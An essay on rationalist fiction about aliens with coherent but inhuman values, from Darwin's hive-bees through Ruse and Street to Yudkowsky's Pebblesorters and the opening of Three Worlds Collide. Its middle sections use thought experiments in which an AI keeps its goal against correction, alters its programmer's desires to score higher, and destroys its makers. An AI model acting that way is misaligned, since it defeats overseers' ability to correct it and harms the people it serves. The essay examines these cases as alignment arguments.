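# Rationalist fiction about alien species with coherent but inhuman values

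## 1871 to 2008: the idea of a species with another morality

Since 2008, writers around the website LessWrong, chiefly the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, have published stories about alien species whose values are coherent but seem pointless or monstrous to human readers. One species cares above all about the number of pebbles in a heap. Another eats most of its own children and thinks it wicked not to. The aliens reason about as well as people do, or better, so stupidity does not explain their goals. The stories therefore bear on an old argument in moral philosophy, which people who study AI have recently taken up, about whether a mind that grows more intelligent will also come to want better things.

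The argument is more than a century older than the stories, and an early round of it concerned bees.

### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. A social animal enjoys the company of its fellows, feels some sympathy for them and does them services. It also has urges, such as hunger, that are strong while they last but hard to recall afterwards. If the animal had a good memory, it would keep comparing these urges with its social instincts, and it would feel pain when it remembered overriding a lasting instinct to satisfy an urge that had since passed. Language would then let the community tell each member how to behave, and habit would strengthen both the social instincts and obedience to the community.

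Darwin recognized that this mechanism doesn't determine which acts the conscience will approve. He thought animals might have a sense of right and wrong but follow very different lines of conduct, just as they have a sense of beauty but admire very different objects. His extreme example was the hive bee. Worker bees are females that normally leave the breeding to the queen. They kill or drive out their brothers, the drones, once the colony no longer needs them, and a queen will attack rivals that could replace her. If people grew up under exactly those conditions, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. An intelligent bee would still have a conscience, which he called an inward monitor. On his account, a worker who spared her brother in a weak moment would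 later feel much like a person who had let down a friend.

*Natural selection* is the process by which inherited traits that help their carriers leave more descendants spread through a population. It can explain the bee's urge, because colonies that stopped feeding idle drones before winter presumably did better than colonies that kept feeding them. But it doesn't show what the bee wants. An *evolved mind*, meaning one whose drives natural selection has shaped by acting on genes, need not care about genes at all. People usually eat cake because they like it, for example, rather than to leave more descendants.

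A creature wants a *terminal value* for its own sake and an *instrumental value* because it helps to get something else, as most people want money. Darwin doesn't say which kind of value the killing is. Perhaps the bee wants a flourishing hive and kills her brothers, the drones, as a means to it, or perhaps she simply holds that brothers ought to die. In an ordinary autumn nobody could tell the difference. But suppose a beekeeper shows her how to feed the drones until spring without harming the colony. She can then stop killing them, unless she wants them dead for its own sake, in which case she will carry on.

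*Coherent values* are preferences that fit together well enough to guide consistent choices, whatever their content. In the standard example of incoherence, someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If he starts with C, he pays to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C. He has C again and is three pence poorer. Darwin's bee can rank outcomes and act on the ranking as steadily as anyone, so whoever objects to her has to object to what she values.

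That objection is an ethical claim, and what could make it correct is a question for *metaethics*, the study of what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true. When the bee and a Victorian clergyman both use the word "ought", they may be disagreeing about one subject or talking about two different ones. A moral realist thinks they are disagreeing and that at least one of them is wrong, regardless of how either feels.

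### Cobbe, Sidgwick and the superior bee

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and campaigner then on friendly terms with Darwin, answered him within months in an essay called "Darwinism in Morals". She did not dispute the evolution of bodies. She argued that ethics, like geometry, has axioms that are necessary truths known by intuition, and that circumstances decide only how they apply. In a world where nobody needed food there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She would have agreed with Darwin if he had meant only that, but she could not count the workers' killing of drones as a form of benevolence. The educated bee's conscience would have reversed the principle itself, and she wrote that the moral sense was then a compass with no pole to point to.

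She also claimed that some peoples had killed infants or the old for many generations because they found it useful, yet she knew of none who had come to feel such killing as a moral obligation. Her evidence was second-hand and would satisfy no anthropologist now, but she was right to look for real cases, since Darwin had given only an imaginary one.

Darwin first replied through his wife, Emma, who wrote to Cobbe on 14 April 1871 that he thought the principle of acting for the good of the community would "still hold sovereign sway" among the bees. He repeated the point in the second edition of his book, in 1874, writing that Cobbe had overlooked the fact that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. Cobbe had also predicted that general acceptance of his theory would bring the end of human virtue. Darwin replied that he hoped few people held their belief in the permanence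 of virtue "on so weak a tenure".

The reply confuses the cause of an instinct with its aim. Killing drones once helped hives survive, but it doesn't follow that the bee cares about the hive's survival. Even if the bee does, Cobbe could still say that a principle that requires sisters to kill their brothers is not what she meant by benevolence. Arabella Buckley, a science writer who had at first defended Darwin on this point, later gave a better account of the difference. In an 1881 book, she described ants as devoted to the community but without sympathy for one another as individuals. Vertebrates can also serve a group, but she thought their sympathy begins with a parent's feeling for its own young and extends outwards, so they care what happens to each member.

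The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed Cobbe's essays in June 1872 and took Darwin's side. He argued that the bees were promoting the general welfare under unusual conditions, so no basic principle had changed. He added that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution" of the hive's population problem. Darwin quoted this remark but doubted it, arguing from the habits of many peoples he called savages, in the language of his time, that human beings had met the same problem with female infanticide, polyandry (one woman having several husbands) and promiscuity.

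This is already the dispute over whether greater intelligence changes values, and Sidgwick's remark left open whether a cleverer bee would change her terminal values or only her means. She might notice that the queen could lay fewer drone eggs, which would spare the colony a massacre but leave her terminal values unchanged. Or she might begin to care about her brothers, which would change her terminal values, but Sidgwick didn't explain how thinking harder would bring this about. He seems to have taken the caring for granted, since only someone who already thinks a drone's death is bad would prefer a solution for being milder.

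Darwin's evidence does not settle the question either. If he fairly described the practices of the peoples he had in mind, those practices show that human intelligence does not guarantee gentleness under hard conditions. They are no evidence of how a mind far above the human level would behave, or of what the same peoples would have done with more food and better medicine.

### Ruse, Street and the realists

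In 1985, the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse moved the question from bees to extraterrestrials in "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?", an essay in a collection on alien intelligence. He asked what natural selection would have built into the Andromedans. He expected aliens to have a morality, because beings that live together need rules of some kind. Whether that morality included a particular human prohibition would depend on how they reproduced and what their social life required.

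Ruse went further with the biologist Edward O. Wilson in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*. They complained that philosophers treated ethical premises like mathematical propositions, the treatment Cobbe had recommended. To counter it, they imagined an intelligent species whose members sincerely regard cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents as highly moral. They pointed out that many animals do such things to survive, and that if humans had descended from a different stock, we might do them too and feel certain that we were right. They went beyond Darwin by arguing that this feeling of certainty is no evidence that morality is objective. Because creatures who feel that moral rules bind everyone cooperate better, selection gave people that feeling. It would have given the aliens the same feeling about the opposite rules.

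Ruse stated this conclusion bluntly and often. He and Wilson wrote in 1985 that ethics is "an illusion put in place by natural selection", a line that opens one of Ruse's later papers. He wrote in the abstract of *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics* that Darwinism points to "an essential relativism about morality", and in Tamler Sommers's *An Interview with Michael Ruse* he described morality as an invention of the genes. He did not expect this knowledge to change people's behaviour much. Beside the interview, the magazine printed a list of things people go on doing in spite of moral nihilism, starting with backgammon, which David Hume played when his scepticism depressed him. If Ruse was right about human beings, people can understand where a value came from and still hold it, and a reflective alien might also keep its values after learning how they evolved.

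*Ruse's Darwinian Ethics and Moral Realism* (2007), an essay on a philosophy blog, places Ruse between two better-known positions. J. L. Mackie held that accepting our evolutionary origins means conceding that ethics has no foundations, whereas Thomas Nagel held that evolution is irrelevant to the foundations of ethics. A comparison with arithmetic helps explain Nagel's position. Evolution produced the brains we count with, but nobody infers that seven would be divisible by two if our ancestors had lived in caves. An alien that believed seven was divisible by two would be mistaken. Realists say the same about Ruse and Wilson's cannibals, whose history, on this view, explains why they believe a falsehood.

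The comparison has a weakness. An animal that sees three lions go into a thicket and two come out is safer if it concludes that one is still inside, so natural selection should favour true beliefs about number. It is much less clear that true beliefs about morality would help an animal more than useful false ones.

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, built her best-known argument on that gap in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She began with the enormous influence of natural selection on what people value. Had we evolved more as lions did, a male might feel called on to kill another male's cubs, and the mother might not hold it against him. Had we evolved more as social insects did, we might value our own survival only so far as it served the community. Street then asked moral realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe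 in. If there is no relation, selection shaped our values without regard to the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they matched it. If there is a relation, realists presumably have to say that our ancestors did better because they could detect moral truths. Street replied that biology offers a simpler explanation, which works whether or not any moral truth exists. Ancestors who felt driven to look after their children left more children.

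Some realists, including David Enoch, look for a way between the two. They suppose that survival, or something close to it, really is good. Selection pushes creatures towards believing that survival is good, because creatures with that belief survive. Their beliefs then match the truth even though nobody detected it, so there is no coincidence to explain. Street objects that this assumes part of the morality in question. The bee illustrates her objection, since a realist bee could argue in the same way that the hive's survival is the good, that selection has pushed her towards believing so, and that her conscience is therefore sound. The argument would reassure anyone who used it, which is a serious limitation but doesn't show that the human user is wrong.

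In her 2009 paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Street discussed what she called ideally coherent eccentrics, people whose values are bizarre but who have made no error of fact or logic. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the man plainly irrational. Street argued that if his values are fully coherent, he has reason to act as he does, because reasons come from what a creature values and what follows from those values. She thought this conclusion sounds absurd mostly because people picture an ordinary human with one odd opinion and fail to imagine how different such a man would have to be.

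How different the man is depends on whether his preferences change at midnight. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, takes up this question. If his preferences do change, he wakes on Tuesday horrified by the operation he has scheduled. Street had pointed out that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self bear the suffering. The reply treats such changes as a complication and argues for another reading of the case. Anyone who invents a strange species can easily write down a value that sounds odd and stable, but it is harder to check that a creature could live by it from one day to the next.

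Street and Parfit disagree about whether rationality requires anything more than coherence. If it doesn't, a coherent alien with monstrous values is making no mistake that an argument could correct. If we can also recognise by reason that agony is bad whatever day it falls on, the alien is missing a truth that a more intelligent alien might come to see. Even then, the realist must also assume that a creature that sees the truth will care about it.

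### Humans in funny suits

Ruse and Wilson described their cannibals in a sentence or two, without dialogue. Novelists and screenwriters had to make aliens talk, and Yudkowsky thought most of them failed to give those aliens inhuman minds. He opens his July 2008 essay *Humans in Funny Suits* with jokes about extraterrestrials who have two legs, a nose and good English, but his main complaint is that they think like humans. He considers even a creature of pure crystal a human in a funny suit if she thinks like a modern English speaker. He found the Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* more alien than most of the aliens on television.

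Yudkowsky blamed the way people understand one another. A human brain is far too complicated for anyone to predict part by part, so we use our own as a model, giving it the other person's beliefs and mood and seeing what it does. Yudkowsky called this empathic inference. It works because human brains share a design, which he attributed to sexual reproduction. Reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so complex machinery that depends on many genes will assemble reliably only if nearly everybody carries the same ones. The method fails on a mind with a different design, and the person using it gets no warning. The artists who drew slime monsters carrying off women in torn dresses found the women attractive and treated this as a fact about the women, without considering what slime monsters would desire.

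Like Ruse, Yudkowsky gave up on values that every possible mind would accept, though he allowed that all humans might share some. But he did not follow Ruse in calling human values an illusion. He wrote in the essay that laughter can be beautiful and valuable even if most minds have nothing like it.

One early commenter thought the standard too high. Nobody has met an alien, the commenter suggested, so an author may as well write "hypothetical humans" who differ from us in the one or two respects the author wants to explore. The commenter's example was Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*, with its three-sexed families. The description also fits Darwin's bee, who has a Victorian conscience, including sacred duties, and one altered instinct. Such a creature is good for isolating a question, but it is poor evidence that the altered part could really vary while everything else stayed the same,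 because the author chose what to change and what to keep.

Yudkowsky's own example of a truly alien designer was natural selection, which builds complicated machines and has no feelings about them. He said in the essay that he had been fighting the same habit of mind in discussions of AI for years. The claim at stake there, since named the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. AI developers now also rely on a blind designer, *gradient descent*. This method measures a neural network's error, calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters (its internal numbers) would affect that error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over huge amounts of data and, in some training, over rewards for good answers produces a *trained model*.

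The essay appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human thinking that the novelist Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, called erudite, "sometimes dry, but always substantive". It later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, Yudkowsky spun off LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for what its members called applied rationality. That March, in a post called *Rationalist Fiction*, he asked where readers could find stories whose characters think in ways that a reader could copy. He ruled out Sherlock Holmes, who finds the right clues as if by magic, which readers can't imitate. The label soon covered much more, including Yudkowsky's long *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began in 2010. In the broad sense, *rationalist fiction* means stories that people in or near the LessWrong community write to make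 a point about reasoning, ethics or minds. The alien stories fit that sense, though the earliest of them predates the forum. Yudkowsky introduced the Pebblesorters, the species with the heaps, on Overcoming Bias in August 2008, less than two weeks after his complaint about funny suits.

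## 2008: the Pebblesorters and their heaps

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes the Pebblesorters, a species that spends its life gathering pebbles into correct heaps and scattering incorrect ones, though none of its members can explain what makes a heap correct. Their philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat, mate or go to work is to sort more pebbles. Correct heaps are therefore their one terminal value, and they see most of what people live for as only a means to that end. Yudkowsky suggests that they may have arisen through runaway sexual selection, in which a mating preference and the trait it favours push each other to extremes over many generations, or that a more powerful mind may have made them as a work of art and then abandoned them.

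The story came out on 10 August 2008, towards the end of a series of essays on metaethics. A Finnish translation and a 2023 animated version followed. Yudkowsky never states the rule the Pebblesorters follow, and at least one early reader missed it until another commenter brought it up.

### A war over 1,957 pebbles

A heap is correct when the number of pebbles in it is prime, meaning a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide evenly. A prime heap can't be split into smaller equal heaps of two or more pebbles. Eight pebbles make two heaps of four, but thirteen always leave some over.

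The early Pebblesorters built small heaps such as 23 and 29, both prime. Then, three thousand years before the story's present, the Great Leader Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his admirers built many more like it. The number 91 is easy to mistake for a prime because it is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't divisible by 3, but it equals 7 × 13. Over several centuries, the best educated Pebblesorters came to feel, without checking for divisors, that 91 was incorrect. They scattered all the heaps of 91, including Biko's original, which he had made of 91 different gemstones.

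The Great War of 1957 is named after the number of pebbles in a heap. Two countries, Y'ha-nthlei and Y'not'ha-nthlei, disagree about whether a heap of 1,957 pebbles is correct, and they fight the planet's first nuclear war over it. The war ends when a philosopher called At'gra'len'ley sets a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19. Since 19 × 103 = 1957, the disputed heap can be divided into 19 equal heaps of 103. Trial division by primes would have found this on the eighth attempt, at 19. Nobody in the story does the division, but both sides find the two heaps so persuasive that they agree to stop building heaps of 1,957, at least for the time being.

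At'gra'len'ley's demonstration works only because the Pebblesorters who see it already apply the principle behind it without knowing it. At'gra'len'ley never states that principle, and a human visitor would not see two heaps of pebbles as a reason to stop a war.

### Relativists, optimists and the AI project

The Heap Relativists are a school of cynical philosophers who deny any progress in pebble-sorting. They think opinions about heaps have drifted at random, and each age calls earlier opinions incorrect because they differ from its own. When someone objects to a heap of 91 with "But... 13!", they answer that treating 13 as a counterargument is one more convention. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus made a similar argument about human values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) begins with his observation that one person thinks good what another thinks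 bad, from which he concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

The Relativists are wrong about the history of heaps, because random drift doesn't explain why the Pebblesorters discarded 91 and kept 23 and 29. But they are the ones who see the danger in the artificial intelligence that the Pebblesorters are about to build. They warn that an AI might decide that heaps of 8 are correct, since it is not a Pebblesorter, and they want a bomb strapped to every computer.

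Most Pebblesorters find this absurd, because they believe in progress. Richer and better educated civilizations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors fought over. Smarter animals also make better heaps. The Pebpanzees, their nearest relatives, make heaps of 2 and 3 and occasionally blunder with a 9, while fish make no heaps at all. A human optimist might similarly cite the abolition of slavery and expect a mind cleverer than ours to be kinder too. Sidgwick seems to have thought something like this about his superior bee.

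The optimists are right that smarter minds have built better heaps, but all of those minds already had brains that reacted to primes. In such a brain, more intelligence makes the reaction more accurate. The trend doesn't show that an intelligent mind without this reaction would try to build prime heaps.

Yudkowsky calls the boldest optimists transpebblesorterists, after the transhumanists who hope technology will take humanity past its present limits. They are sure that a superintelligence would immediately see that a heap of 8 is incorrect, and that a mind too stupid to see this would be too stupid to be a threat. Reassured, the Pebblesorters keep throwing algorithms together on big computers until some kind of intelligence emerges.

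Yudkowsky had once been an optimist of this kind. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (June 2008), he criticized people who hoped that an AI left perfectly free would become virtuous by itself, and he included his younger self, "Eliezer1996", among them. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he wrote that in his youth he had felt a duty to obey an external morality if he ever found one, and had been willing to question even the value of human life because of it.

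### How an AI could know that 91 is composite and still build it

Yudkowsky imagines that Biko had lived to build an AI that was an *expected utility maximizer*. Such a machine gives every possible outcome a score and picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Biko's machine gives an outcome one point for each heap of 91 pebbles. The optimists predict that once the machine grew clever enough, it would see its error and rewrite its scoring rule to favour a sensible number, such as 101 or 103.

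The machine would judge any change to its scoring rule by the rule it has now. If it has enough pebbles for about a million heaps and keeps its rule, it will build a million heaps of 91, worth a million points. If it adopts a rule that favours 101, it will build heaps of 101, which are worth nothing under its current rule. So it leaves the rule alone, although it can factor 91 instantly and foresee that later generations of Pebblesorters will be revolted by its work. It may even find the factors useful, since seven rows of thirteen are easier to count than a pile.

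When Pebblesorters call a heap incorrect, they are stating a fact about the number of pebbles and expressing an urge to scatter them. Pebblesorters always experience the two together, so they assume that anyone who learns the fact will feel the urge. The machine learns the fact without feeling anything about it. One commenter on the story wrote that nobody doubts a superintelligent AI would know what we want, but it might not care.

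Yudkowsky chose the easiest case for his argument, a utility maximizer, which judges any change of goal by the goal it already has and so resists changes almost by definition. One reader of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* thought this was a reason never to build one. He proposed instead giving an AI extensive knowledge of what people consider right and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running while it made that judgement, and where the code would have come from. The reader answered that other code might have written it, under the influence of data, in ways no programmer could follow. That is a reasonable account of where the code might come from, but it gives no reason to expect the judgement to be kind.

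The essay also makes the more general claim that no argument could convince every possible mind. Yudkowsky considers the roughly two to the power of a trillion minds that a description of a trillion bits or less could specify, and notes that a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This counting proves little on its own, because some claims do hold for all possible minds (none of them can send a signal faster than light, for instance). His physical argument is better. If a mind accepts a certain moral argument when a particular transistor puts out +3 volts, an engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under a trapdoor, who climbs out at the right moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts. For the argument to convince every possible mind, something would have to stop him, such as a little blue woman who came out of nowhere and strangled him. Yudkowsky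 concludes that compulsion "is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

Possible minds can disagree about facts as well as morals. After someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each colour, gives a 5/7 chance that the next ball is red. A mind that initially expected mostly white balls can obey the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. Nobody concludes from this that the barrel's contents are a matter of taste, so a possible mind's rejection of a moral argument doesn't make morality a matter of taste either.

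A moral realist can reply that the grey man is irrelevant, because moral truths were only ever supposed to persuade a *rational* mind, and a mind with a saboteur in it is broken. But a mind with false beliefs about barrels loses its bets and eventually fails at whatever it is trying to do, whereas Biko's machine predicts the world perfectly and builds every heap it sets out to build. The realist can still call the machine irrational, as Parfit called the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, and nothing in the story refutes that. But this kind of irrationality would not make the machine less effective, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires in the form philosophers later gave it.

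### What "right" names

If the Relativists and the optimists are both mistaken, Yudkowsky needs a third view. He had set it out twelve days before the story, in *The Meaning of Right*.

He starts with a child tied to a railway track. If it is right to save the child, it is also right to flip the switch that stops the train, to pull the string that flips the switch, and to press the button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backwards from results to the actions that lead to them. If you keep asking why, you eventually reach something that people want for its own sake, such as the child's survival. The remaining question is what people mean when they call the child's life good.

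Yudkowsky imagines a mind that effortlessly perceives the remainder when the number of objects in front of it is divided by 5. Seventeen stones and two stones look alike to this mind because both leave a remainder of 2. The mind may know no arithmetic and have only five words for the five different looks. No physical label on the stones gives the remainder, but it is still true that seventeen stones have the same look as two, and anyone who says they look like three is wrong. The Pebblesorters perceive primes in much the same way.

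Yudkowsky argues that people perceive rightness this way too. The word stands for an enormous question that nobody can write out in full. The question starts with whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives, and it includes every argument that would change our minds if we heard it. He calls this a computation, meaning a procedure that has a definite answer whether or not anyone has worked it out.

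Yudkowsky treats "right" as a fixed computation with one input, the action. It does not take the person as a second input and judge the action by whatever that person values. If somebody slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because "right" would keep the meaning it had before he took the pill.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, published two days before the story, he explained this with a pair of calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculator computes 2 + 3. The second computes what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any answer it displays is correct, even 9. If "right" meant "what I want", people would be like the second calculator and could never make a moral mistake.

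He uses a numerical example to show why an AI built on the wrong model would be dangerous. Suppose its programmer tells it to do what the programmer wants, and it scores outcomes by how much there is of the thing wanted and how strongly the programmer wants it. Then 20 units of something the programmer weakly wants might score 20, while 30 units of something the programmer strongly wants might score 60. If the first thing is scarce, the AI can score higher by altering the programmer to strongly want something abundant, such as iron atoms, and then supplying plenty of it. A Pebblesorter AI with the same flaw could teach its makers to love heaps of 8.

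Yudkowsky thought his account also dealt with a problem raised by G. E. Moore. Moore argued that for any description of goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether a thing that fits it is really good. Yudkowsky thought this question seems open only because we cannot see our own minds well enough to recognize that the long description and the word "good" refer to the same thing. A Pebblesorter who has just learned about primes might likewise admit that 13 is prime but still wonder whether a heap of 13 is really correct.

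### Disagreement and error

Richard Chappell, a philosopher who writes the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objected that the theory makes moral disagreement impossible. Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally thinks it isn't. If Bob's statement only means that Bob's morality forbids abortion, then it may well be true, and Sally's view doesn't contradict it.

Yudkowsky replied on the day the story appeared, saying that Bob cannot directly see what his own morality implies. A computer program can be short enough to fit on a card and still produce an output that nobody could predict by reading it, and a person's values may be like that. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or be influenced by a religious upbringing that, by his own standards, should no longer count. If he and Sally are asking mostly the same question, they can disagree about the answer, and at least one of them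 is mistaken.

The two sides in the war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles were in this position. Both were trying to answer the same question, and Y'not'ha-nthlei corrected its wrong answer after hearing a good argument.

Humans and Pebblesorters have no question in common. Yudkowsky says the same of two imaginary machines, one that fills the universe with paperclips and one that fills it with pencils. They will get in each other's way, but they don't disagree about anything. He advises against describing other people this way, since even most psychopaths may share more with us than a paperclip machine does.

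In *The Bedrock of Morality* (2008), Yudkowsky gave the Pebblesorters their own moral vocabulary. They split a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19 because they *p-should*, and the result is *p-right*. Humans and Pebblesorters can then agree about everything, including that sorting pebbles is p-right but pointless and that music is good but p-pointless. When a commenter under the story joked about a Pebblesorter mystic who preached against building heaps and whose neighbours killed him, Yudkowsky answered that the neighbours "Pebblesorter::should have". The notation comes from the programming language C++, where it marks a name as belonging to one part of a program. He added that such a name has nothing to do with the same name elsewhere.

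### The charge of relativism

Many of his readers thought this was just a more complicated form of relativism. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, said that people usually call such a position moral relativism or, more technically, anti-realism. Another commenter pointed out that relativists need only deny that there is a universal standard, as Yudkowsky seemed to do. They need not be selfish or think that everything is permitted.

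Yudkowsky rejected the relativist label. A relativist in the ordinary sense thinks that slavery was right in societies that approved of it. On Yudkowsky's theory, slavery was wrong there too, because "wrong" means the same thing whichever society is being discussed. He also insisted, in *The Bedrock of Morality*, that human beings really are better than Pebblesorters because they care about sentient lives, though he granted that Pebblesorters are p-better than human beings. If asked which of the two standards he should follow, he would say that "should" already refers to the human one.

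The charge is partly fair. A Pebblesorter philosopher could publish the same essay with the prefixes swapped, and every sentence would be as true as in the original. Under the theory, therefore, two species whose interests collide can bargain, fight or avoid each other, but neither can show the other that it is wrong. Most people who hope that morality is objective want more than that. Unlike relativists, though, Yudkowsky still allows that a whole society or species could be mistaken by its own standard.

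Ord also asked when the question gets fixed. If a person's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she wrong either before or after it? Under Yudkowsky's theory, a change that comes from a good argument is a discovery and one that comes from a pill is damage. But most real changes, such as those that come from growing up, joining a church or moving to another country, lie somewhere in between. He held that a person's morality determines what counts as a good argument. That may be true, but it won't help her much if she suspects that her morality has been damaged.

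The claim that Pebblesorters aren't talking about morality at all is harder to accept. The word they use to judge heaps guides what they do, they go to war over it, and they presumably teach it to their young. An anthropologist who landed among them would probably translate it as "right" and report that they have appalling views about what is right. Yudkowsky wrote "correct" throughout the story, and readers understood him.

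Four years later Yudkowsky restated the theory by saying that moral judgement is logic all the way down. The philosopher Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agreed with much of this, including the point that no rearrangement of the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies. But logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci thought Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed one, that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He argued that such axioms come from the biological needs of social animals like us. A commenter suggested that the two men hardly differed, since Yudkowsky could say that biology explains why we care about this logical structure and not the paperclip one. Pigliucci disagreed, because he thought this concession abandoned the claim that morality is logic "all the way down".

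The Pebblesorters make the commenter's point easier to see. Yudkowsky's slogan fits the question of whether 1,957 is prime, since arithmetic alone settles it. Pigliucci's correction applies when we ask why anybody would go to war over the answer, because explaining that requires the history of the species.

### What readers objected to

Several commenters on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* thought the Pebblesorters had less to fear than the story implies. One argued that a superintelligent AI would easily work out that they were talking about primes, so if they told it to make correct heaps, it would never make one of 8 or 1,957. He also said that anyone who programs an AI to communicate with people will give it a similar morality without trying.

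The first half of this is plausible, since primes are a simple pattern and a mind that missed them would probably miss a lot else. But the argument assumes that the Pebblesorters have already got the machine to aim at correctness, which is the difficult part. Suppose they show it a list of heaps with a verdict beside each. A list from Biko's time marks 91 as correct, which fits the rule "build what Biko's followers approve of" but not "build prime heaps". If the list contains no mistakes, both rules fit, and they give different answers only when the machine meets a large heap that the Pebblesorters misjudge. The Pebblesorters can't check which rule it has learned, because they don't know what a prime is. Readers feel confident about the machine only because they can see the answer from outside, which nobody can do for human morality.

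Other readers complained that a single simple rule is a poor model of human ethics. Yudkowsky would have agreed that human values are more complicated, since he described them as a thousand shards. The simplification doesn't weaken his warning about AI, because if a machine can understand a short rule and be indifferent to it, it can also be indifferent to a longer one.

The simplification matters more for Yudkowsky's view of disagreement. Because every Pebblesorter has the same rule, every dispute about heaps has an answer that both sides would accept once they saw it. One commenter doubted that human beings share any such rule, even unconsciously. Another pointed out that some people treat a pig as a machine for turning corn into meat while others consider it the moral equal of a human being, and he saw no way for either side to convince the other. Yudkowsky expected people to agree more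 if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, because human brains have a common design, but he admitted they might not. The story isn't evidence either way, because it assumes that all Pebblesorters share a rule.

The Pebblesorters have computers and nuclear weapons and are close to creating AI, yet they have not noticed prime numbers. One reader said that this spoiled the illusion for a while. Others replied that the story is a thought experiment, and that a pattern too complicated for the Pebblesorters would also have been too complicated for the readers. That is a good defence of the writing, but it makes the Pebblesorters weaker evidence that an advanced civilization could stay ignorant of its own values, because their ignorance is there for the reader's convenience. In 2026 the LessWrong post *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?* questioned whether a sentient creature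 could have a terminal value that never changes. Biko's machine avoids both problems, since it has an exact description of its goal and need not be sentient.

Commenters disagreed about how the Pebblesorters would react if they learned the rule behind correct heaps. One guessed that many of them would feel their civilization had lost its basis. Another expected celebrations, because they could stop fighting and calculate the answer, and the point of their lives had always been to build correct heaps rather than to wonder which ones were correct. The second guess fits the story better, since people who learn why sugar tastes sweet don't usually stop liking it.

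### A sequel in the comments

One reader wrote a continuation in which a brilliant young Pebblesorter decides to study the judgements its people make about heaps, extract what they have in common and build an AI around the result. A traditionalist objects that the Great Book already lists every verdict anyone has needed. The researcher answers that the new method can also handle novel cases, such as 300,007 (which is prime). A Heap Relativist asks why they should favour the rule merely because it is theirs, and mentions a hypothetical species called humans who would be as happy with nine pebbles as with seven. The researcher accepts this but sees no reason to care, since the humans "aren't right".

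The researcher succeeds, and the AI starts turning everything within reach, including the Pebblesorters, into prime heaps. The Relativist is the last one alive. It achieves enlightenment as the AI begins to make its body into a heap of 300,007 pebbles.

The plan parodies Yudkowsky's own proposal that an AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. A reader commenting on the original story had worried that the same method would lead a Pebblesorter AI to go on sorting pebbles, and thought this showed the method could go badly wrong. Another commenter replied that it sounded like the method working well.

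By Pebblesorter standards the sequel ends happily. Unlike Biko's AI, this one both knows the rule and cares about it, and Yudkowsky had written in *The Bedrock of Morality* that Pebblesorters would gladly give their lives for a machine that sorted the galaxy. They die because their rule places no value on Pebblesorters. Human values do include human beings, as another commenter pointed out. But a human researcher who copied most of our long question and left out the part about staying alive could cause the same ending, which hardly anyone would want.

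## 2009: how the Babyeaters came by their values

Yudkowsky gave the Pebblesorters hardly any history, but less than six months later he invented a species whose history is supposed to explain its morality. The Babyeaters appear in *Three Worlds Collide*, an eight-part novella that he began publishing on 30 January 2009. He said in an introduction that he wrote it to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to account for morality without appealing to anything outside the natural world. Peter Watts, who wrote *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while the instalments were still appearing, thought it was the sort of first-contact story Jonathan Swift might have written if he had known game theory.

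### First contact

The story is set in a future where AI never worked but people travel faster than light along wormholes called starlines. In the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human research ship visits the remains of an exploded star and finds an alien ship there. Either ship could shut down the other's shields and leave it to burn. The human pilot offers to put up a defence, which the aliens might take as a threat.

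The commander, Akon, treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The aliens have left their defences down, so he leaves his down too. The pilot is less impressed, because the aliens' technology is about ten times weaker and the humans could break any shield they put up, so the aliens lose nothing by looking friendly.

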